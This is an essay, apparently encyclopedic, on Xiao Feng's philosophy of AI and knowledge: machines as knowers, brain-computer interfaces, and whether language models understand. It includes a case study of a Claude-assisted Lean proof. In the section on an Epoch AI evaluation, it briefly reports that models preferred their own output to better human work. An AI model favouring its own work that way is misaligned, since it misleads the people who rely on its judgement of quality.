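# Xiao Feng on artificial intelligence, cognition and knowledge

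## Xiao Feng's work and the question AI puts to the theory of knowledge

Xiao Feng (肖峰) is a Chinese philosopher at Shanghai University who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects epistemology, the branch of philosophy that asks what knowledge is, who can have it and what justifies it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Issue of Cognitive Subject* (Xiao, 2022) lists his affiliation with the university's School of Marxism, and *大模型的理解力之争与理解观新叙事* ("The dispute over whether large models understand, and a new account of understanding"; Xiao, 2024) also lists its Institute of Intelligent Philosophy and Culture. A different Xiao Feng, a professor at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, works on AI algorithms, data mining and transport modelling.

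Xiao Feng probably held earlier professorships at Jiangxi Normal University's School of Marxism and at China Youth University of Political Studies. The author's note to Xiao (2019), *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示* ("What the view of machines in *Capital* suggests about the application of AI"), lists both for a Xiao Feng born in 1956, but does not mention Shanghai. The evidence that he is the same person is the name, which has the same characters, and the subject. The 2019 essay came out of two state-funded projects, one on the philosophy of AI and the other on contemporary epistemology as seen from the philosophy of information technology, and the later papers are in the same field.

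### The knower

Epistemologists use the term "cognitive subject" (认识主体), or more simply "knower", for whoever does the knowing. Suppose a doctor sees a shadow on the left lung in a chest scan and concludes that the patient probably has a tumour. The doctor is the knower. If a colleague asks for reasons, the doctor can point to the edge of the shadow and recall similar patients.

Now the hospital installs software that marks suspicious areas. Often the mark only helps the doctor notice a shadow, as a magnifying glass would, and the doctor then recognises it. But sometimes the software marks a region where the doctor sees nothing. Its record on past scans is better than the doctor's, and a biopsy later confirms a tumour there. Did anyone know about the tumour before the biopsy? The doctor had good grounds for trusting the software, but could not name anything in the image that supported the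 diagnosis. The software had detected a pattern, and philosophers disagree about whether that can amount to knowing.

One reply is that the doctor knew, just as people know the temperature from a thermometer without understanding how it works. On this view the software is an instrument, however good it gets. An opponent can answer that a thermometer measures only the one quantity its maker chose, whereas the software reaches a conclusion that nobody wrote into it and that would otherwise have required a person's judgement. Xiao takes up this dispute in the abstract of the 2022 paper, writing that AI "challenges the epistemological consensus that humankind is the only cognitive subject".

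Small changes to the example lead to Xiao's other topics. If the doctor receives the software's output through a brain-computer interface, a device that links brain activity to a computer without going through nerves and muscles, the human knower may have changed. If the software writes up the case in fluent prose, we can ask whether it understands what it wrote.

### Knowledge from practice

In much English-language epistemology, a knower is someone who holds a true belief for good reasons, whatever their place in the economy. Marxist philosophers instead hold that knowledge arises from practice (实践), the material activity by which people change the world, with productive work as the basic case. People learn what things are by working on them and test their ideas by acting on them. Such a theory needs an account of who acts, so who the subject is becomes one of its central questions.

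Li (2020), in *毛泽东“实践论”的创立与20世纪上半叶中国认识论的开展* ("How Mao Zedong founded the theory of practice, and how Chinese epistemology grew between 1900 and 1950"), credits Mao with shifting the focus of Chinese Marxist philosophy in the 1930s from ontology, the study of what exists, to epistemology. Mao's theory of practice also continued a much older Chinese discussion of how knowing relates to doing. According to Li, Chinese Marxist philosophers spent much of the later twentieth century working out how to develop the theory and get beyond it. AI is a new case for them, which Mao did not have to consider.

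In a footnote to the 2019 essay, Xiao quotes a passage from Mao's "On Practice" that gives a fair idea of how the theory works. It concerns workers who smashed machines in the early days of industry. Mao held that these workers were still at the stage of perceptual knowledge, at which they grasped separate aspects of capitalist society and the outward connections between them. They could see that they had lost their living to the machine. According to Marx, whom Xiao quotes in the main text, workers still had to learn to distinguish the machine from its capitalist use and to attack that use instead. In this example, knowledge grows as people act and struggle, and the knower is a whole social class whose interests are at stake.

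A machine would struggle to meet this standard. *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject?*, an analysis based on Marx's philosophy of practice, argues that people transform the world and form themselves through material production, and that this is how they come to set intentions, choose between values and bear responsibility. An AI system's actions are determined by algorithms and data, and it has no purposes of its own and no place in the social relations of production. The paper's conclusion concerns moral subjects, but the same premises could also be used to argue that a machine cannot be a knower. Yuan Wei starts from a similar position in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* and argues more broadly that because AI is a product of human practice and does not itself engage in practice, it is not human and will not surpass or rule humanity as a whole.

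Whether machines can engage in practice depends on what counts as practice. A warehouse robot changes the physical world, and some programs adjust their behaviour based on the results of their actions. If practice means acting on things and learning from the outcome, then some machines already engage in it. To exclude them, a defender of the argument needs the more demanding sense, in which practice is activity that follows one's own purposes and takes place within a shared social life. That definition is reasonable, but the argument then depends on claims about purpose and society that need their own defence. Someone who judges knowers by their results will also not accept the step from "cannot engage in practice" to "cannot know".

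Chinese philosophers have given different answers. Hu and Gao (2022), in the philosophy of science pages of the *Journal of Beijing Normal University*, treat intelligent machines as both tools and subjects. They argue that a machine can be a partner in cognition and even a "relatively independent" subject, although its intelligence comes from people. *The Cognitive Status of AI* offers a more conservative answer. It starts from extended cognition, the thesis that a person's thinking can take place partly in tools outside the body. It argues that AI can be a working part of such a system, but only because people hand over some of their agency to it, and that people keep the authority to say whose cognition it is.

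### From Marx's machines to language models

Three of Xiao's papers show how the question has shifted.

| Paper | Journal | Question | Text used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao, 2019 | 马克思主义研究 (*Studies on Marxism*), no. 6 | What does Marx's account of machines explain about AI and its social effects? | Full text |
| Xiao, 2022 | *Frontiers of Philosophy in China*, vol. 17, no. 2 | Are humans still the only knowers, and how should people and machines divide cognitive work? | Abstract |
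| Xiao, 2024 | 社会科学 (*Social Sciences*), no. 1 | Do large language models understand, and what should "understand" mean? | Abstract |

The 2019 essay begins with Marx's definition of labour power as the sum of the physical and mental abilities that a living person uses to make something useful. Machines reproduced and strengthened the physical abilities. Xiao calls this "artificial physical ability" (人工体能), by analogy with "artificial intelligence", and treats AI as the next step, in which technology does the same for the mental abilities. On this view, AI is a more advanced machine and need not be regarded as mysterious or superhuman.

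The analogy extends to how the two technologies work. Marx observed that factory machinery breaks a craftsman's complicated movement into simple, uniform ones. A specialised tool performs each of these quickly, for as long as the power lasts, and the machine system joins the results. Xiao finds the same sequence in computing. An algorithm divides a hard problem into easy ones, which ultimately reduce to operations on zeros and ones. The computer solves these very quickly and without tiring, then combines the partial solutions into the full one.

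Xiao derives both the strength of AI and its limit from this. A machine has to beat people at its part of the work, or nobody would build it. But a single device has a single job, such as recognising images, translating or playing Go, so it cannot match a person's ability to coordinate many skills and improvise. Xiao allows that a system of many such devices could become steadily more comprehensive, much as systems of machines came close to matching a skilled hand. Xiao also argues that only humans have the standing of a subject, because people can understand machines but machines cannot understand people. On this view, even when passengers at an automatic ticket gate have to do exactly what it requires and seem to be obeying it, the gate is subordinate to them.

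The AI Xiao describes in 2019 is weak AI, which does particular cognitive tasks. Strong AI would have cognitive ability like a person's. Writers define the two terms differently, which causes some confusion. Wei (2025), in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How should AI development choose?"), equates weak AI with specialised systems and strong AI with embodied or general ones, and objects that this leaves no room for anything in between. Many English-language philosophers follow John Searle, who used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. A system could be strong AI in Wei's sense but not in Searle's, since it might handle almost any task and still have no experience of anything. Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, questions the idea of a smooth path from narrow AI through general intelligence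 to superintelligence, and finds technological, philosophical and ontological breaks along the way.

The argument from specialisation is now much weaker, mainly because of large language models. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating that prediction, adding a little text each time. Yuan Yulin (2025), in *从三种复杂句看ChatGPT是不是随机鹦鹉* ("Is ChatGPT a stochastic parrot? Evidence from three kinds of complex sentence"), contrasts this with human speakers, who go from experience and concepts to words. A single model can translate, summarise, write computer code and answer questions about law, and it learned these skills in training, without a programmer breaking the tasks into steps. The hardware still does binary arithmetic, as Xiao wrote, but the simplicity of each step does not obviously limit what billions of steps can do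 together. This objection does not affect Xiao's other claim, that machines cannot understand people, because that claim does not depend on specialisation.

Much of the 2019 essay is about politics. Xiao follows Marx in blaming unemployment and alienation on the capitalist use of machines, and extends the argument to AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that AI will put people out of work and create a "useless class". Xiao replies that such people are useless only to capital, which can no longer profit from them. If society as a whole owned the wealth that AI creates, they could turn to study, art or other work of their choosing. The essay also discusses brain-computer interfaces as a means of reading minds and perhaps one day controlling them. Xiao later treats these interfaces as a topic in epistemology, asking what happens to the human knower when a device is joined to the brain.

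By 2022 Xiao's emphasis had moved from ownership of the machine to the question of who does the knowing. In the abstract of that year's paper, Xiao expects the development from weak to strong AI to change what it means for humans to be the cognitive subject. Xiao judges that existing AI lacks human cognitive ability, and that the pressing question for now is how people and machines should divide the work of finding, checking and judging knowledge. Xiao keeps, almost unchanged, the 2019 idea that human beings are the purpose technology serves and that this should govern what people let machines do. The publisher gives 15 June 2022 as the publication date on one page and 23 April 2023 as the issue date on another. If Xiao had finished the text by the earlier date, "existing" AI meant AI before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

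The 2024 paper deals directly with large language models. In the abstract, Xiao describes a dispute between those who deny that such models can understand as humans do and those who think they understand in some sense. Xiao proposes revising the idea of understanding itself and wants to "enrich the meaning of artificial or machine understanding". Xiao's position had shifted since the 2019 essay, which stated in a parenthesis that only humans are subjects and treated machines' inability to understand people as settled.

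## Whether a machine can be a knower, and what people should keep for themselves

In the 2022 paper, Xiao does not call the machine a knower but leaves open the possibility that it could become one. Xiao judges that the AI of the time lacked human cognitive ability, then asks how people and machines should divide cognitive labour. Xiao answers that machines' abilities alone should not decide this, and that the division needs a foundation in which "the technical possibility is governed by the value orientation". The value is that human beings are the purpose. From it Xiao derives the direction machine intelligence should take and the limits on the power that machine intelligence gives to knowers, and concludes that "people will always be able to reserve the subject status for themselves".

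Most of this is easy to accept. The hospital in the earlier example could let its software send diagnoses straight to patients, but that is no reason to do it. Wang and Zhang make the same point in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, and they want to protect people's usefulness, their natural instincts, social fairness and the stable growth of culture. They also propose that people should assess a technology before adopting it, adjust the rules as it develops and review the results at each stage.

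The last step is harder to justify because Xiao's premise is about the present limits of AI, while the conclusion includes the word "always". The word "reserve" is also ambiguous. A chess federation can reserve its world title for humans, but it cannot decide by rule who plays the best chess. If being the subject is like holding the title, people can keep it for as long as they like, but that doesn't show whether machines know things. If it is like playing the best chess, nobody can reserve it.

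The claim that machines do not know things as people do is factual, while the claim that people should remain the knowers is normative. Xiao's own account of strong AI suggests that the factual claim may not hold forever. The normative claim could still hold if the factual one fails, but it would not guarantee that people will always be able to remain the knowers.

### Who knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true?

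A recent case in mathematics shows how the roles can be separated. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane with real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). If it is true, mathematicians have the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant that lets a computer check every step, without an accompanying paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

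Alpöge gave Claude expert guidance over months of repeated work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he steered the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So Claude did more than carry out Alpöge's existing plan, at least towards the end. No person could have typed 17 million lines in that time, so the model must also have written nearly all of the code.

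Both people and software did the checking. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any such proof. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement rather than another? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step?

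The first question concerns what people mean, so software could not settle it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project in which people had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had then vetted that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For the other three questions, people relied on programs. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations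 behind them and found no errors.

Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, a tool that uses Claude to write and run programs, and so did Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Whether the proof passes depends on the checkers, not on who or what starts them, so Claude is not marking its own work. Rubinstein also published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the test.

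Any mathematician who has followed the checks knows that the theorem is true, much as people know the temperature from a thermometer, but may not know why it is true. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and proved none of them outright. A much shorter Lean proof, of about 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November, but someone still has to understand it. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, whose report Torres summarises, expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it.

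The case for counting Claude as a knower is better than the case for the kernel. The kernel confirmed every step, yet hardly anyone would say that it knows the Riemann hypothesis. It would check a proof that two plus two is four in exactly the same way. Claude also had to find the steps that led to a proof among a vast number of valid ones that did not, and this ability is a large part of what we admire in a mathematician.

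A sceptic can reply that nobody had good reason to believe Claude's argument until the checkers had passed it, but human mathematicians' proofs need checking too. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. If needing an outside check disqualified a knower, very few people would know any difficult mathematics. A better objection is that Claude does not understand what it proved, but that is a separate dispute.

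Xiao's division of labour fits the roles here fairly well. The machine did much of the finding and nearly all of the step-by-step checking. People chose the question, fixed what the statement means and decided to accept the answer. Xiao's value premise also affects what remains to be done. The work would be over if the only aim were to establish that the theorem is true, but if the aim is for people to know more mathematics, somebody still has to turn the proof into an explanation they can follow. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, also cited in Torres's summary, expects that to take years.

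### Is judgement still a human strength?

One reason to leave the judging to people is that they are better at it, but they would have to keep testing whether this is still true.

One test might compare how many experiments a model and a group of experts each need to answer the same research question. Another might ask experienced researchers to grade the finished work. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second if it needed few experiments to find answers but could not identify which answers mattered.

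The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, set six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

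### Yuan Wei and Yang Qingfeng

Arguments based on what machines can do now may fail when the next model arrives, so some philosophers argue from what a machine is. Yuan Wei (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, argues that AI cannot engage in practice because it lacks purpose, creativity and self-awareness. Marx wrote that the worst architect is ahead of the best bee because the architect pictures the house before building it. Yuan argues that a machine has no such plan. It follows rules that people wrote, or it runs a learning algorithm whose method and scope people set.

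Yuan also sees practice as working in two directions. People put their knowledge and ideals into the things they make, and they learn what things are like by working on them. A machine can do neither. It has no ideals to put into anything and no needs of its own, and in this respect it falls short even of an animal, which needs to eat. It also doesn't really learn, because it needs a new algorithm outside its particular setting. Yuan sums AI up as "machine 2.0".

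Yuan's claim that AI cannot invent anything or find a method beyond the range its algorithm sets has aged badly. Claude's training algorithm did not contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and neither did anything that people had written. The proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to Torres's summary of the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, and a defender of Yuan could say that it only recombines existing ideas. But human proofs build on earlier work too. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, argue more generally that the bottlenecks in AI can in principle be solved. They appeal to functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, and to the related idea that the same mental state can exist in different materials.

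The point about needs holds up better. Alpöge wanted a proof, and nothing suggests that Claude would have looked for one unprompted. Still, it is hard to see why a knower must have needs. Being hungry has no bearing on whether a mathematician knows a theorem. Yuan also begins by defining practice as what sets humans apart from all other living things, which largely assumes the conclusion that machines cannot practise.

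Yang takes the opposite view in the 2025 essay, which describes three breaks in the development of AI. In the technological break, AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. In the philosophical break, superintelligent agents become subjects of knowledge. The third break concerns existence, because humans would then live alongside a new kind of being. Yang already sees a degree of subjecthood in RT-2, a robot-control model from Google DeepMind that can work out which object to use as a makeshift hammer.

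Yang admits that AI does not fit the usual idea of a knower. Humans gain knowledge by reasoning from memory to a conclusion, whereas AI only stores and encodes information. Yet large models already give researchers new and valid knowledge, along with false statements, or hallucinations. Machines that learn from their own interactions with the world might one day have knowledge that does not depend on human bodily experience. Yang thinks this overturns the traditional theory of knowledge.

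One can accept everything Yang says about memory and still draw the opposite conclusion. A library holds a great deal of knowledge without knowing anything. If AI has no memory or experience of its own, perhaps it is just a very good source of knowledge for people, and the old theory can stand. Yang needs a reason beyond useful output to count the machine as a knower. The hammer example does not provide one, since the robot was carrying out a user's command. Yang would have to rely on future machines for an answer, and the essay is presented as a speculative study of future possibilities.

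### What people have reason to keep

The normative claim could hold even if the factual claim fails and some machine does know things as people do. The philosopher Tong Shijun, of East China Normal University, has defended it on roughly those terms. Lü (2026), in *学者论道AI浪潮* ("Scholars discuss the AI wave"), reports a talk in which Tong allowed that machines may come to think in people's place, but said that people should still never give up their position as subjects or their first-person point of view. Tong said that a decision you make about your own life is completely different in nature from one a machine makes for you. In Tong's view, AI may be an assistant, or at most an agent acting on someone's behalf, but never the master. *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject?* also warns that people who hand over their moral judgement will gradually lose the capacity for it, and that blaming the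 machine will hide who really holds power.

These arguments work well for choices about how to live but less well for questions of fact. If the software finds tumours more reliably than the doctor, a patient has little reason to want the doctor's opinion to prevail. Insisting on it would put the doctor's standing ahead of the patient's health, which is hard to reconcile with Xiao's own premise that human beings are the purpose. But doctors who stop reading scans will eventually be unable to notice the software's mistakes, so a hospital might sensibly accept some extra cost to keep them in practice. It can train doctors and have them check the software for this reason without denying that the software knows.

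Xiao's value premise also allows for subjects other than human beings. Yang points out that an AI that was a subject could still treat human beings as its highest end, and imagines one that would switch itself off when people asked. So even if technology ought to serve people, people may not be the only knowers. That premise does imply that people should decide which questions are worth asking, what risks are acceptable and who answers for mistakes. Whether they can always do so depends partly on how well they can still judge the work machines give them.

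## How brain-computer interfaces change the human knower

The doctor in the earlier example reads the software's output on a screen, so the boundary between doctor and tool is clear. An implant makes it less clear. In another 2022 paper, *脑机接口与认识主体新进化* ("Brain-computer interfaces and the new evolution of the cognitive subject"), published in 求索 (*Qiusuo*), Xiao claims that such devices raise people's cognitive abilities and make the "extended subject", a person whose thinking runs partly through tools, more real. Xiao also claims that brain and machine may fuse into a single knower, a hybrid subject (人机混合认识主体), and that the class of knowers widens to include people with impaired abilities and people with enhanced ones.

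### From brain signal to sentence

An interface records brain activity, filters out noise, classifies the remaining signal and turns it into a command or a word. Zilio (2020) explains in *Extended mind and the brain-computer interface* that the user has to learn too. During training, people practise mental tasks, such as imagining a movement, that change their brain signals in ways the software can detect. The sensors may sit in a cap on the scalp, or surgeons may implant electrodes in the brain, which gives a more precise signal.

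*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark et al., 2026) follows "T15", a 45-year-old man whom ALS had left paralysed and barely able to speak intelligibly. Surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out.

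T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. When the researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. Everyday conversation went less well. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% as exactly what he had tried to say, corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct.

Signals can also travel from the machine to the brain. In deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and other conditions, an implant sends current to targets deep in the brain. Newer versions detect a rhythm linked to the symptoms and adjust the current to match. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) reports that stimulating the area of the cortex that processes touch can produce stable, precise sensations, which help people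 handle objects. It adds that speech devices still provide no such feedback, and that much of the evidence on interfaces comes from single participants or very small groups.

A speaker can get feedback by ear, though. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a device that turns brain signals into a voice in under 10 milliseconds, so that users hear themselves and can adjust as they speak. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone, in her own words.

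### Otto's notebook

Whether such a device becomes part of its user depends on what can count as part of a mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally in about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen in about a third of that time. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that does the rotation. Using the implant seems to be thinking just as much as mental rotation is, and the button differs from the implant mainly in being outside the skull. They argue that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we shouldn't deny that it is cognitive just because it happens elsewhere.

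They extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. Otto wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga does the same from memory. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Four features of the case support this:

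- Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed a piece of information for it to count as a belief, since people may also acquire beliefs without noticing. They conclude that Otto himself is an extended system of organism and notebook, which is the natural way to read Xiao's "extended subject".

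Zilio reports a well-known objection from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa that using a thing constantly does not make it part of the process it supports. A pianist may spend all day at a piano, but the piano does not become part of the pianist's mind. Clark and Chalmers can answer that the notebook matters because of its role in guiding what Otto does, and that constant use is only one of their conditions. That answer creates a difficulty for Xiao, because if location does not matter, putting electrodes inside the skull cannot by itself make the extended subject more real. The interface has to be more dependable, easier to use or more trusted than older tools, and at present Otto's notebook is more dependable because it does not change his words.

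### What present devices support

Xiao says in the paper that interfaces can both repair and enhance human cognition, according to Tan Yong's (2024) summary in *对脑机接口技术引发"主体消失"的哲学分析* ("A philosophical analysis of how brain-computer interfaces bring about the 'disappearance of the subject'"). Repair is already happening, but enhancement is mostly a prediction, since none of the trials described above gave a healthy person a new cognitive ability.

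T15 already knew what he wanted to say, so the speech decoder restored his ability to express thoughts more than his ability to have them. But he also used the system to browse the web, send emails and work. On the Marxist view that people learn by acting on the world, restoring someone's ability to act also restores a way of learning.

The claim that the class of knowers widens also needs care, because T15 was a knower before the operation, and it would be odd and insulting to say otherwise. The claim makes more sense if it is about taking part in the conversations through which people learn. People learn much of what they know by asking others and being corrected by them, and someone who can hardly speak is cut off from much of that. Interfaces now help a few people rejoin these conversations, but knowers with enhanced abilities do not yet exist.

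Tan mentions an idea similar to the hybrid subject, the "fused subject" (融合主体) of Yi Xianfei and Wan Liyang, who expect it to change people's cognitive structure, bodies and society. *Brain-Machine Intelligence and the Problem of Consciousness* concludes that current systems have not achieved reliable conscious experience or given users a full sense of control, though it expects better control signals and feedback to help. Users who don't feel fully in control of a device have probably not fused with it.

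A close connection between person and machine would also not be enough to make a hybrid subject. T15's decoder contributes words, but it makes no claims of its own and nobody would ask it for reasons, so T15 is the only knower and the decoder is his tool. If Xiao's fusion did happen, it would complicate the assurance in Xiao's other 2022 paper that people can always reserve the status of subject for themselves, because some of those people would be partly machine.

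### An illustration: five words out of a hundred

Suppose a woman tries to say 100 words through a decoder like T15's, and it gets 95 right. For the other five, the brain signal is unclear, and the language model fills each gap with a wrong word that fits the context.

This case is invented, but its error rate is realistic. T15's sentences averaged about 10.7 words. If each word independently had a 95% chance of being right, a sentence of that length would have about a 58% chance (0.95^10.7) of containing no errors. In T15's case, 53.3% of sentences had no errors. The comparison is rough because sentences vary in length and errors tend to cluster.

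The five words may not all express what she thinks. If one is "large" where she tried to say "big", the sentence still means what she intended. If another is "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday", she appears to say something she does not believe. If a third changes "I suspect" to "I know", she appears to claim knowledge she does not have. The language model is little help with the last two errors, since either word fits the sentence.

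If she reads the sentence and leaves it unchanged, she takes responsibility for it, like someone who signs a letter that a secretary drafted. But it still isn't a record of what she was thinking when she tried to speak. T15 could correct each sentence and rate its accuracy, which let him disown the machine's mistakes.

The decoder shares only some of the four features of Otto's case. She depends on it whenever she wants to speak at any length. It is also fairly easy to use, if it resembles T15's, which took about 20 minutes to set up and then ran for up to 19 hours without further help. She accepts its output automatically only if she stops checking each sentence, but then "Tuesday" goes out in her name. The five words also fail the test of past acceptance, because she never chose them. They come from patterns in other people's writing.

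But Clark and Chalmers drew up these conditions for stored beliefs, and the decoder carries out a step in speaking. The Tetris implant is a closer comparison. Human brains also select words without the speaker being aware of it, and sometimes they select the wrong one, which we call a slip of the tongue. We don't deny that the process belonged to the speaker, but we don't treat the word as the speaker's opinion. Similarly, the decoder could be part of how she speaks even though the five words are not what she thinks.

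The language model's errors tend towards what people usually say. This does little harm to a speaker with a commonplace thought, but it should worry anyone interested in knowledge, because new ideas often take the form of improbable sentences, which the decoder is most likely to get wrong.

### Xu Zhizhi on transparency

Xu Zhizhi (2024), in *自创生认知理论* ("Autopoietic cognitive theory"), agrees that interfaces extend cognition beyond the skull but thinks Clark and Chalmers's theory explains this badly. The theory does not require tools to be transparent, meaning that people use them without having to attend to them, as a practised driver changes gear. It also still treats thinking as work on internal representations, states that stand for things in the world. Xu instead proposes an enactive account, in which cognition is something a living being does in dealing with its surroundings. Xu prefers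 an autopoietic version, which starts from the way living things continually produce and maintain themselves.

Some defenders of extended cognition have added the missing condition. According to Zilio, the philosopher Richard Heersmink requires trust and transparency before a tool counts as integrated with its user. Present speech decoders would do poorly on this test because the user has to watch a screen for mistakes. A fast synthetic voice might do better. Transparency may be a good sign that a tool has become part of someone, but it doesn't show that the tool is accurate. In the illustration, the less attention the woman gives the decoder, the more of the five words she will miss.

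Xu's complaint about representations is harder to answer. T15's decoder works by matching brain activity to speech sounds, but engineers can find such a match useful whether or not the brain works with representations. Some of what happened in the trial also fits the enactive account well, because T15 and the software adapted to each other. T15 switched from voicing his words to mouthing them silently because it tired him less, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. Meanwhile, the software kept recalibrating to his changing signals. But only T15 was alive, so if cognition belongs to systems that maintain themselves, he is the knower and the decoder is part of his surroundings. Xu's theory may therefore explain present interfaces better than extended cognition does, while leaving less room for Xiao's hybrid subject.

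### Tan Yong on the disappearance of the subject

Tan accepts that interfaces can strengthen the knower but asks whether they could also abolish it, and describes three ways this might happen. For Hegel, spirit develops by coming to know itself through human beings. Tan argues that once machines can read and convert human thought, humanlike machine intelligence may follow and could take over this role. But the ability to read thoughts does not imply the ability to have them. T15's decoder produces sentences only because T15 is trying to say something.

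The argument from Foucault is less direct. In *The Order of Things*, Foucault argued that "man", as both the object of knowledge and its starting point, was an invention of the late eighteenth century and might vanish again. This way of thinking starts from human limits and looks for what lies behind people's ideas. Tan holds that interfaces would undermine it by turning thoughts into zeros and ones, with nothing behind them to look for, and by linking brains so that people share knowledge instantly and without error. But a string of digits still needs interpreting, and T15 had to say which of his sentences were right. Error-free links between brains remain speculation, and even with them a person would have to decide what to look up and work out what it meant, so human limits would remain.

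Žižek's *Hegel in a Wired Brain* (2020) concerns the gap between a person's inner life and the outside world. That gap would close if thoughts could act directly on the world and other people could access them directly. Žižek thinks that an "empty subject" would survive without the hopes and anxieties that fill a private mind. Tan replies that a subject without them would no longer be human. Tan also accepts that all three disappearances are only possibilities within the theories they come from.

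Current speech interfaces leave Žižek's gap open, because they decode the attempt to speak, and T15 can still think something without trying to say it. A device that picked up thoughts before the user had decided to voice them would close that gap. People need to be able to consider an idea, find out that it is wrong and drop it without asserting it. An interface that took this ability away could make its user worse at knowing things, even if it made communication much faster.

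## Whether large language models understand

The speech decoder in T15's trial picks words that fit the rest of the sentence. ChatGPT composes whole answers by predicting text in a similar way. Specialists disagree about whether such a system can understand language. Yuan Yulin cites a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language processing, in which 51% thought a model trained only on text could understand language, given enough data and computing power, and 49% thought it could not.

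Xiao's 2024 paper is about the dispute over whether large language models understand. According to its abstract, those who deny that the models understand argue mainly from embodiment (the body's part in thinking) and from how the models work, while those who think the models do understand argue from function and subjective experience. Xiao traces the dispute to two ideas of what understanding is.

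On the humanist view, understanding is tied to human experience, the body and meaning. Zhang Qingxiong holds in *从哲学角度探讨人工智能的理解问题和对人生的影响* ("AI's understanding and its effect on human life, discussed philosophically") that human understanding involves self-consciousness, rational reflection and the development of ideas. On the functionalist view, understanding something means being able to do what someone who understands it can do. Many functionalists also care about the inner process behind the behaviour, so they need not accept that right answers are enough for understanding.

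The abstract lists the grounds on each side without naming anyone who holds them. The versions below come from other writers.

### Bodies and parrots

Wang and Cui (2026), in *Unsurpassable Understanding*, use cognitive linguistics, which explains language through general features of human thought and experience. Their argument from embodiment runs roughly as follows:

1. People understand language partly by activating bodily experience.
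2. Generative AI has no bodily experience to activate.
3. So it does not understand language as people do.

Few people would deny this conclusion. To show that the models do not understand at all, Wang and Cui would need a stronger first premise, that nobody can understand language without bodily experience. They offer some support for it by listing faults in what AI writes. They argue that AI lacks the perspective of several senses and the ability to map one kind of experience onto another in metaphor, and that its writing leaves out values and has serious problems with reasoning.

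Readers can check for such faults, which strengthens the argument, but the faults may also disappear. It is already hard to attribute a general failure of reasoning to Claude, which found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge's guidance. If the metaphors become good too, a defender of the argument will have to say either that bodily experience was unnecessary or that the missing understanding doesn't show in the text.

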